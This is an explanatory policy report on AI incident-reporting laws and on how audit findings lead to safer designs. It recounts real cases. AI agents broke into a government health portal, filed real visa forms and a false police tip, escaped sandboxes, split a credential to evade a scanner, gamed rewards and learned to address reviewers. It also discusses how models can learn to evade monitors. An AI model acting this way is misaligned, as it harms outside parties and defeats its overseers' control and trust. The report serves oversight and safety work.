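Article 73 of the EU AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The Act defines these as incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The developer must investigate the incident, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect the search for causes. Operators who discover a serious incident must tell the developer immediately, and then the authorities.

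Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

SB 53 requires reports of four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm: death or injury caused by stolen model weights, death or injury caused by the developer losing control of a model, or a catastrophic risk that comes to pass. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition, according to Fischer and Presta, and take effect at the beginning of 2027.

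Two older American rules offer a comparison. Since 2021, NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, has ordered companies to report serious crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. When Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian in 2023, the company had one day to file its first report. NHTSA extended the deadline for first reports to five days in June 2025. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires hospitals and manufacturers to report when a medical device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that hurt nobody but would probably cause death or serious injury if they happened again, and must keep a file on each event for two years or the expected life of the device, whichever is longer.

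| Rule | What triggers a report | Who must be told | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (postponed) | A serious incident with a high-risk system | National authority | 15 days after learning of it; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident with one of the most capable general-purpose models | EU AI Office | Without undue delay |
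| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | State emergency office, or a suitable public authority if lives are at risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 (from 2027) | Essentially the same as in California | State authorities | 72 hours |
| NHTSA's order (June 2025 version) | A serious crash soon after automation was in use | NHTSA | 5 days |
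| FDA device reporting | Death or serious injury; for manufacturers, also dangerous malfunctions | FDA and the manufacturer | 10 working days for hospitals; usually 30 days for manufacturers |

The last two rules depend on facts that a company can establish quickly, such as whether automation was on or whether a patient was hurt. A carmaker must report even if it believes the human driver was entirely at fault. A developer in California first has to decide whether it lost control of a model, or whether a model's deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it has an interest in concluding that it doesn't have to report.

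The infusion example shows how unevenly the rules cover safety-critical work. If the overdose seriously injured the patient in an American hospital, FDA rules would probably require the hospital to report it to the pump's manufacturer, because those rules cover user errors as well as device defects. SB 53 would probably not require anything from the developers, since using the patient's old weight is not a loss of control. In the EU, Article 73 mostly leaves injuries from medical devices to the existing rules for those devices.

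### Eighty-four days in Australia

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI had an internal agent research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. The government said the agent had not accessed any personal information, according to AP's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*.

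Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses nearly 100 pages of emails and messages, which the government released in November, to reconstruct what followed. It dates the break-in to the early hours of 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, at an address it uses for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the country's main cybersecurity officials learned of it nine days after it arrived.

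The email came 84 days after the break-in. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* also gives this figure. About 55 of those days passed before OpenAI's security team documented the breach, and 29 passed after. A law with a 72-hour deadline from discovery would have required a report by 15 August, 26 days before the email was sent. California's 15-day deadline would have required one 14 days before the email. Neither deadline would have shortened the first 55 days, when OpenAI had a record of the break-in but had not found it. Shortening that period would require a duty to search the logs, or at least to monitor agents that have internet access.

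The case counts against the security argument for delay. OpenAI's disclosure framework, published on 16 September, puts incidents that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track", although the company says it will publish an initial notice as soon as possible. Keeping the incident from the public may have protected the portal, but keeping it from Services Australia left the agency running a portal with a weakness that an AI agent had already exploited. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI later apologised and acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting for its investigation to finish.

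A legal duty to report would not have fixed the government's part in the delay. The minister responsible for the agency admitted that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. Any reporting law needs a recipient who knows how to handle a report at any hour.

### Twenty visa applications

In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted visa applications to the US State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form during a test. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and used that instead (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It filed 20 incomplete applications, one in May and 19 in August, and the department processed none of them.

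Another Claude model used a form on the Philadelphia police website to submit a false tip about a homicide. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic noticed it 72 days later. In early October the police learned what had happened, and they criticised the delay.

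These cases support the argument for voluntary disclosure better than the Medicare breach does. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the White House and the affected agencies within about two weeks, though it appears no statute clearly required this. But the company also decided for itself that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". That seems right for a blank visa form, but the police are better placed to judge the impact of a false tip in a homicide inquiry.

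The State Department received 20 strange applications and the police received an odd tip, but neither could tell that the sender was an AI agent.

On 9 October, ten days after the administration's accord was signed, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force went further than the accord by declaring that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. However, the statement named no penalty or means of enforcement, as TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* noted, citing Axios. The Force later put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents.

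### A reportable attack in Brussels but not in Sacramento

The Hugging Face attack tested two existing laws. California officials said it did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. California's law, the first in America written for serious AI incidents, therefore did not require a report. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition the three states share.

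OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office, which considered the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack, because it did not kill or injure anyone or disrupt critical infrastructure. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidance is not binding.

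The duty was vague but still useful here, because it gave a regulator grounds to demand more than the company had first offered. Nobody in California could do that under SB 53. Companies can reasonably object that they should know in advance what they have to report. That supports a clearer definition, but a fairly precise definition can exclude the events that alarmed people, as SB 53's did.

### How long companies usually take

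Manifold Security, which sells security products for AI, keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. By 30 October it listed 59 incidents that occurred between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of the incidents (about 14) and the exact model and version in 12% (about seven).

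Manifold benefits when businesses worry about agents, and it decided what counted as full disclosure. Its ledger also includes only incidents that became public. Incidents that companies are still concealing would presumably raise the median, as would incidents from the summer of 2026 that come out next year. However, the 70 days include the time before the company noticed anything, so they overstate how long companies knowingly delayed disclosure. In the Medicare case, about two-thirds of the delay came before the company noticed.

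Some companies that gave no root cause may have withheld it, but others may not have found it, as happened to Anthropic with Mythos 5. Omitting the model version is harder to excuse, because a developer knows which model it was running and other customers need that information to tell whether they are at risk.

Google's case suggests that companies choose some of these delays. Its Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only after The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. The Mitiga executive puts the delay at about four months, apparently counting from the breach in May.

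### What GovAI recommends

GovAI published Zaheed Kara's brief on 18 September, before the accord and before most of these incidents became public. The brief makes seven recommendations to American states and the EU.

The first two would require developers to report near misses as well as actual harm, and incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use as well as after release. The second change matters a great deal because the Medicare breach, the visa applications and the Hugging Face attack all happened before any customer was involved.

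Kara would then require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Neither California nor the EU requires them now. METR's work at OpenAI depended on an invitation.

Two more recommendations are that the law specify what data developers must preserve and that it require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions, presumably so that a victim can learn whose agent it was. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in four days before OpenAI established that the agents were its own. If the visa form had carried a mark identifying the sender as Anthropic's agent, the State Department could have called the company in May.

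To encourage early and candid reports, Kara suggests piloting "safe harbours", which protect a company from some consequences of what it reports. The last recommendation is to require developers to plan repairs, and to have someone check that they carry them out and that other developers hear the lessons.

### Too many reports, or too few

One objection to reporting near misses is that a regulator could receive more reports than it can review. When Anthropic searched its own transcripts, it found only one serious incident for every 2.3 million automated flags. Nobody proposes reporting every flag, but a company that fears a penalty for missing something has a reason to report too much, and a small regulator would struggle to find the important reports.

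One solution could follow the FDA's rule on malfunctions, which makes a near miss reportable only if a repeat would probably cause death or serious injury. A pump that briefly shows the wrong time does not qualify. For AI agents, the law could require reports only when an agent reached a real outside system or disabled a control. Companies could report other cases voluntarily, as the October practices suggest. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which studied nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, also considers thresholds for mandatory reporting alongside voluntary channels.

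Under-reporting seems the bigger problem so far. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. They propose making reports easier to file and setting standards for their contents. They also think the Act covers the wrong companies, because it identifies models by the money and computing power spent on training them, whereas an agent's danger depends on its autonomy, its tools and where it is used. A small, cheap model that controls an infusion pump would fall outside the Act. Developers of openly published models cannot see what others do with them, so Matias and Zhang want reports from everyone in the supply chain, which would include the hospital that uses the pump.

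### Reports as evidence in court

A useful report explains what failed, when the company discovered it and which safeguards its engineers knew to be weak. Hoefer observes that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. Companies have reason to worry about this, since Australia's inquiry is examining whether OpenAI could face criminal charges after the company itself reported the Medicare breach. National Law Review already advises companies to run their investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so that legal privilege protects the results. Companies that take this advice may have less to share with others.

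Companies may face less risk of prosecution in the United States than they fear, though civil claims are a separate matter. The main American hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and Fischer and Presta point out that no person clearly did so when an agent acted by itself.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an earlier proposal, recommends protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. For voluntary schemes, it suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith. The deposit would give companies that join a financial reason to report, even when disclosure could cost them money.

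A safe harbour could easily go too far, for example by cancelling a patient's claim over an overdose because the hospital reported it. A narrower version would keep the company's own analysis out of court but leave the logs available to both sides, as the American rules on aircraft accidents do. Under the FDA's rules, a report is already not an admission that the device caused the harm. Nobody has yet shown that a large company would respond to this kind of protection the way Denmark's air traffic controllers did, so Kara's suggestion of a pilot scheme is sensible.

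The law could require companies to preserve evidence and notify victims without waiting for that experiment. A company admits nothing by keeping its logs, and it can tell Services Australia about a hole in the agency's portal without including an analysis of its own mistakes. The 2026 cases support making both duties compulsory, with a deadline of days for notifying the victim and a longer one for publishing the cause. Developers could meet most of the duty to preserve evidence by following their existing October practices.

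### Federal demands in December 2026

By the start of December, several groups in Washington were asking for mandatory reporting, but Congress had not passed a law requiring it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which she had introduced with a Republican, Jay Obernolte. The new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. It would override only less strict state laws, so New York and Illinois could keep their 72-hour deadlines. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him.

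The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for mandatory incident reporting, liability rules and government authority to block the release of models that pose catastrophic risks. More than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of incidents soon after they happen and advise Congress on how to respond. Other proposals, such as the ROOT CAUSE Act, would create a body to investigate incidents.

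Democrats have also promised to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. From January their committees will be able to subpoena records without any new law, but this would cover only the incidents that lawmakers choose to pursue. Passing a law will be harder because Democrats will probably need Republican votes, even with at least 56 Senate seats.

Within the administration, Michael's reporting process could help put the Super Intelligence Force's demand into practice. The Force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI around the beginning of February. Australia's government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

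## How audit findings change the next design

Somebody has to turn the finding into a change and check that the change works, because reporting the overdose within 72 hours would not stop Agent B from using another old weight the next morning. Investigators work out why the event happened. Engineers then write a new safety requirement and change the model, its tools, its permissions or the procedures around it. They build a test that reproduces the original failure and run it on the new version. They also revise the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Someone with the authority to refuse decides whether to release the new version, and someone monitors it in use.

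OpenAI went through most of these steps in 2026 with a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened during limited internal use. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the test's instructions were to submit them to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment that was supposed to block outside access, and then submitted the results publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. In another case, a scanner stopped the model from using an access credential, so the model split the credential in two and rejoined the pieces when the program ran.

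OpenAI suspended access and built new evaluations from these failures. It found its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained this model to remember them. It also added a monitor that follows the whole run, instead of judging each action alone, and can pause the session. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity and restored limited access.

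The account doesn't say how many situations OpenAI replayed or how many actions the safeguards missed. At least one miss also looks more serious than its minor rating. The model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill, and the command failed only because it timed out. Judged by its outcome, the command would be rated harmless, but the next one like it might not time out.

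### How CAST looks for causes

Failure attribution can identify the faulty step without explaining why nothing caught it. Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) is a method for finding out why. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it from an accident model she proposed in 2004. In that model, safety depends on how the parts of a system interact, so an accident can happen even when every part works as designed.

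Wong and Pawlicki (2025) write in *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* that, to keep a system safe, a controller needs appropriate goals, a way to change the system's state, an accurate model of the system, and feedback about its current state. A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation.

A CAST analysis has five steps:

1. Collect the basic facts about the event.
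2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback comes back.
3. Examine how each part contributed, starting with the equipment and working up to management.
4. Look for flaws that affected several parts at once.
5. Recommend changes, with a plan for carrying them out and monitoring them.

In the third step, investigators identify each controller's responsibilities, its unsafe actions, and the circumstances and any mistaken beliefs that explain them. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* uses the 2006 crash of a Comair flight in Lexington, Kentucky, as an example. No part of the aircraft had failed, but the crew took off from the wrong runway, which was too short for it.

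The pilots had not checked their compass heading against the runway's, and they had broken the rule against unnecessary conversation. An inquiry focused on blame could have stopped there. The CAST analysis also found problems that would have remained for the next crew if the pilots had simply been replaced. Construction had changed the route to the runway, and the crew's chart did not show the change. The airport had faxed a notice to the airline, which did not include it in the crew's flight papers. A single air traffic controller was handling both the tower and the radar, because managers had treated the spoken guidance to use two people as a preference.

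### CAST and the infusion

The hospital already had its 24-hour rule for weights, and CAST would ask why nothing enforced it. Suppose that interviews and system records produced these findings:

| Part of the system | What went wrong | What explains it | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-record system | It returned 80 kg without a date | Its designers expected people to read the date on a screen | Return the weight with its unit, date and source |
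| Agent B | It calculated a rate from the old weight | Its instructions did not mention the age of a weight | Refuse to calculate without a current weight |
| Agent A | It passed on 8.0 mg per hour | It had no check on Agent B's inputs | Reject any rate that arrives without a dated weight |
| Clinician | She approved the rate | The screen showed the rate but not the weight, and she had dozens of other requests | Show the weight and its date beside the rate |
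| Pump | It ran at 8.0 mg per hour | Its only limit was 12 mg per hour | Check the weight against a bedside scale before starting |
| Hospital managers | They approved the agents without testing old weights | The supplier's tests all used current weights | Test with outdated and missing data before any release |

The fourth step of CAST looks for a pattern across the rows. Here, the date of the weight disappeared at the first step, and every later check relied on the number alone. Requiring a second clinician's approval would therefore do little, because both clinicians would see the same screen. Wong and Pawlicki give a similar example from radiotherapy, in which a clinic adds a second check of each treatment plan but both checkers miss the same error because they are rushed.

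The hospital could turn this into a requirement that the pump not start until it has confirmed, without relying on either agent, that the calculation used a weight from the past 24 hours. The requirement needs an exception for emergencies when nobody can weigh the patient. The clinician could then enter an estimated weight, and the pump could apply a stricter limit.

Replaying the overdose is the minimum test of the new design. A few variations would make it much more informative:

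| Test | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|
| Repeat the original case with the weight from the earlier admission | The pump does not start, and staff receive a request to weigh the patient |
| Remove the date from the weight | The same |
| Copy the old weight into today's notes, so that it has today's date | The pump finds that the scale disagrees and does not start |
| Block the start, then let Agent A continue working | Agent A reports the problem and does not look for another way to start the pump |
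| Supply the correct weight of 60 kg | The pump starts at 6.0 mg per hour without a harmful delay |

A fix that only checked dates would miss the copied weight. The tests include the blocked start because OpenAI's long-running model looked for ways around obstacles. The final test matters because a pump that often withholds necessary drugs could injure more patients than the original fault did.

CAST takes effort, and Wong and Pawlicki report that healthcare staff have found some of its concepts unfamiliar and the control structure hard to draw. In studies comparing it with root cause analysis, the usual method in hospitals, CAST identified more causal factors. That is a reason to use it after a serious event, but identifying more causes helps prevent another event only if someone acts on them.

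### Why proof is costly

The calculation for Utah's 250 reviewed prescriptions also works here. To claim with 95% confidence that the fixed system fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 infusions, the hospital needs *n* independent trials without a failure, where:

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

That is about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the hospital needs about 47,400 in total to make the same claim. At 20 infusions a day, 30,000 would take more than four years, and the developers would almost certainly update their agents in that time. A new version can fail in new ways, so the earlier trials would no longer be enough to support the claim.

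A simulator could run 30,000 infusions much faster, but the simulated infusions would have to be independent and representative of real patients and staff. Running one scenario 30,000 times would mostly measure how reliably the system handles that scenario.

Even representative trials may rarely test the fix. If one infusion in 200 involves an outdated weight, only about 150 of the 30,000 trials would test how the system handles one. If all 150 succeeded, the system could still have a failure rate of about 2% in such cases. The hospital could learn as much about outdated weights by running only 150 varied cases that involve them. If its estimate of one in 200 is right, 150 clean results would be enough to claim that outdated weights cause a failure in fewer than 1 in 10,000 infusions.

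Showing that a fix controls a known hazard takes relatively little testing, but showing that the whole system is safe takes a great deal. Passing the 150 tests doesn't justify a developer's claim that its agent fails less than once in 10,000 infusions, because that claim is about the whole system.

The hospital's original safety case probably included a claim that the clinician's approval would catch a wrong dose. The overdose refuted that claim, and every conclusion that depended on it needs new support. Adding a paragraph about dated weights to the old argument would leave the faulty claim in place. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the same idea to developers of the most advanced models, who should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

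Someone then has to decide whether the evidence justifies a release. With 150 targeted tests and no long record of use, the hospital might start on one ward, with a nurse checking each rate, and keep the old manual procedure ready. It should also decide beforehand what would make it stop the rollout. Counting the pump's refusals and the staff's overrides would give an early warning. If staff override half of the refusals within a month, the new check has probably become another request that people approve without reading.

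### Weak remedies in hospitals

Hospitals have investigated their own errors for decades, but many of the findings seem to lead only to minor changes. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 302 analyses from eight years at an American academic medical centre. Only 106 of them proposed solutions. Of the 731 solutions, 20% were training, 19.6% were changes to a process and 15.2% reinforced an existing policy. Several types of event happened again despite repeated analyses.

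A larger Australian study found much the same. In *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, Hibbert and colleagues (2018) examined 1,137 recommendations from 227 root cause analyses in Victoria and rated 8% as strong, 44% as medium and 48% as weak. Weak remedies, such as training and reminders, depend on people remembering to do something, while strong ones change the equipment or surroundings to make the error difficult or impossible.

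These ratings measure the type of remedy, not its effect on patients, and a well-designed training course might achieve more than a badly designed machine. But a memo telling clinicians to check weights would not have helped much in the infusion case, because the clinician's screen did not show a weight.

Shallow analysis often leads to weak remedies. According to Wong and Pawlicki, hospital analyses commonly stop at human error without asking what led to it. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, now requires investigators to identify a preceding cause for every human error and bars them from naming a procedure violation as a root cause. An equivalent rule for AI agents could require investigators to trace every "model error" to a preceding cause, such as a missing field or a test that nobody ran.

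### The 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. It was the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX. A sensor that measures the angle of the wings to the airflow had given a false reading, and software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. MCAS relied on that one sensor, although the aircraft had two. Boeing and its regulator identified MCAS as dangerous within days of the crash.

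On 7 November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on how pilots should respond. Boeing began work on a software change. In December, the FAA estimated that leaving the software as it was would lead to about 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet, according to an analysis that the US House transportation committee made public. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

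Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first accident, killing all 157 people on board. Another false reading had triggered MCAS. The pilots cut the power to the motor moving the tail, as the procedure required, but they could not regain control. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft. The FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to push the nose down only once for each event. Pilots also had to train in a simulator.

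The investigation had found a cause and the regulator had quantified the danger, but passengers depended on a weak remedy until the stronger one was ready. An estimate that spreads 15 crashes over decades may have made a delay of a few months look acceptable, even though it could not show when the next crash would happen.

An AI agent's operator can usually shorten this period by withdrawing a permission. That afternoon, the hospital could stop Agent A from starting pumps and have nurses start them until the new version had passed its tests. This would take staff time and might introduce some human errors, but the hospital could do it without waiting for new software.

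### How often recommendations lead to action

Unlike the FAA, which can ground an aircraft, the NTSB can only recommend changes. It has long reported that recipients act acceptably on about 80% of its recommendations. This suggests that a respected investigator can bring about many changes through publicity and technical credibility, even without the power to give orders.

The percentage doesn't measure how quickly recipients act, however. After a train collision in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, the Board began calling for technology that could automatically stop a train when its crew made a mistake. In 2008 Congress required a modern version on many lines, and the railways finished installing it at the end of 2020. A recommendation can count as a success even if people died, before it was adopted, in accidents it would have prevented. The Board also decides whether a response is acceptable,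 and it sometimes accepts a different measure from the one it proposed.

An AI investigations board would need to publish how many of its recommendations are eventually adopted and how long they stay open. In a brief for GovAI, Kara goes further and calls for someone to check that developers make their repairs.

### Waymo and the school buses

A quick software change can also fail to solve the problem. In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. In October 2025, NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, opened an investigation after a video showed a driverless Waymo car going around a stopped bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses since the start of the school year, at least five of them after Waymo told the district that the software had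 changed.

In December, Waymo filed a recall covering just over 3,000 vehicles. The remedy was a software update that Waymo had already sent out in November. But its cars continued to pass stopped buses in Austin, and in January 2026 the NTSB opened an investigation of its own.

In one January case, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings, a car stopped and sent a remote human assistant a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. Changing how the software recognises buses would not prevent this, because the person meant to correct the software made the mistake. A CAST analysis would have included the assistant in the control structure from the beginning, along with what the assistant could see on the screen.

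The district's evidence came from cameras on its buses, so it did not depend on Waymo noticing its own errors. The update may still have reduced the rate of violations, but nobody outside the company could calculate the change without knowing how many stopped buses the cars met before and after it.

### What AI developers changed in 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, explains that the company used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more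 evidence from smaller runs.

OpenAI also announced that it would halt a process if staff could not confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert was false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. That delay may be acceptable for a training run in a sealed environment, but it would be far too long for a pump or a trading system like Knight's. In September, OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before frontier training runs, which would move the argument about safety to before the dangerous model exists.

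A pause in training gives engineers time but does not prove that they used it well. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access. The August work had evidently left at least one way for an agent to get out.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes the company's response to its own incidents. After stopping its cybersecurity evaluations, the company built a classifier that detects when a model is trying to escape a test environment or has unexpectedly reached the internet. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger sandboxes.

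Its new rules for outside testers show how a finding can become a requirement. The prompts in these incidents wrongly told the model that it had no internet access. Prompts should now instead forbid the model from using the internet. Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look for one elsewhere. Testers should try to break out of the sandbox before testing begins.

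Some of the measures in the same announcement predate the July findings. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as rewards a model could earn by cheating. Around then, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic acknowledges that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman, complains that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

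By September, Anthropic had tested several of its changes, which separates them from those that either company had only announced:

| Change | Published evidence |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's live monitors | They reliably caught the behaviour from the incidents, though Anthropic gives no rate in its summary |
| Anthropic's filter for autonomous coding | It would have blocked two of the three main incidents |
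| Anthropic's newer models | They took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated replications, against about 80% for Mythos 5 |
| Anthropic's rules for outside testers | Announced, with no results |
| OpenAI's monitor for long runs | It caught considerably more in a small replay, with no figures |
| OpenAI's August pause and 30-minute rule | Announced, with no published comparison of before and after |
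| OpenAI's safety cases before training | Proposed |

The drop from 80% to 30% is encouraging, but Anthropic is cautious about it. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. They also differ from Mythos 5 in many ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one change. A model that takes a severely harmful action in 30% of trials would not be acceptable in a hospital without strong controls.

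All of these tests came from the companies that made the changes. A monitor can pass a replay of past failures and still have weaknesses that a determined tester will find. METR's *Updates* reports that outsiders found such weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

### Fixing only the last failure

Designers tend to work on the failure in front of them, as Knight did after its $7.5 million loss. The MIT notes compare this to whack-a-mole, because people treat each symptom without changing the process that produced it. Anthropic's experience partly supports this criticism. Its pre-release tests had previously never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within its limits and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. The tests now cover the 2026 incidents, but Anthropic thinks other gaps probably remain.

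Similar incidents can have different causes, so a developer that copies another's remedy could miss its own problem. A legal commentary published by Mondaq compares three cases from the summer of 2026 in which agents under test affected outside systems. OpenAI's agents escaped through a vulnerability. Anthropic's models had internet access because of a configuration error. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given its agent internet access. Better sandboxing might have stopped OpenAI's agents, but it would not have prevented access that the testers intended to provide.

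Fixing a fault should include looking for others like it. The hospital would correct how Agent B handles weights, then test it with old kidney results, old allergy lists and laboratory values in the wrong units. It could also hide some past failures from the engineers and use them only in the final test. If the new version handles the failures the engineers studied but not the hidden ones, they have probably repaired only individual cases.

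OpenAI reports, without publishing data, that when its models improved on evaluations built from real incidents, they also behaved more safely in use. If the claim holds up, studying past failures can help prevent different ones.

### Teaching a model to hide

If a developer trains a model on audited failures by penalising it whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving, the model may learn to evade the monitor and keep misbehaving. The next audit would then show fewer failures even though the agent was no safer.

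Anthropic had seen a mild version of this in February, while training a model called Mythos Preview. The model began writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that had never mentioned one. It also exploited a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a version from three days earlier and changed the training environments. It separately discovered that it had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning in a fraction of its training runs. Anthropic tries to avoid doing this because it could teach a model to conceal its real reasons.

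Developers can reduce the risk by changing the model's training. When Anthropic added its new classifier to the training environments, it modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Developers can also remove tasks that reward cheating, which are a likely source of the behaviour. To test whether such tasks contribute to it, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating had been rewarded or could have been. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and tried to get around monitoring. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

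That experiment supports cleaning up the training environments, but it does not prove that bad environments caused the real incidents. Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test not used in training. In a related experiment, Claude developed methods for reducing alignment failures, but Anthropic did not check whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

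Auditors can guard against an agent that has only learned to sound careful by keeping at least one monitor that developers never use in training, and by judging the agent on its effects as well as its reasoning. Repairs that do not depend on the model are better still. For example, a pump that checks a bedside scale will refuse an outdated weight whether or not Agent B has become more careful.

### Approving changes in advance

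Regulation can delay a repair. In the United States, the manufacturer of an authorised medical device generally needs the FDA's permission before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This review gives an independent body a chance to catch a bad fix, but patients may be using the faulty version in the meantime.

Since December 2022, American law has allowed the FDA to authorise some changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's 2024 guidance for devices that use AI describes three parts of the plan. The manufacturer lists the modifications it expects to make. It sets out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the data it will use and the results a new version must achieve. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and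 together. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use.

If Agent B were a regulated device, its plan could allow the developer to tighten the checks on patient data and retrain the model on records from more hospitals. The protocol could require the developer to add a test for each confirmed incident and every new version to pass all of these tests. A version that failed could not be released under the plan.

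The plan would cover only repairs that someone had anticipated. Connecting the pump to a bedside scale would probably require a new application, because it would change another device and how the two work together. The developer could still warn hospitals and switch off automatic dosing while the application was pending.

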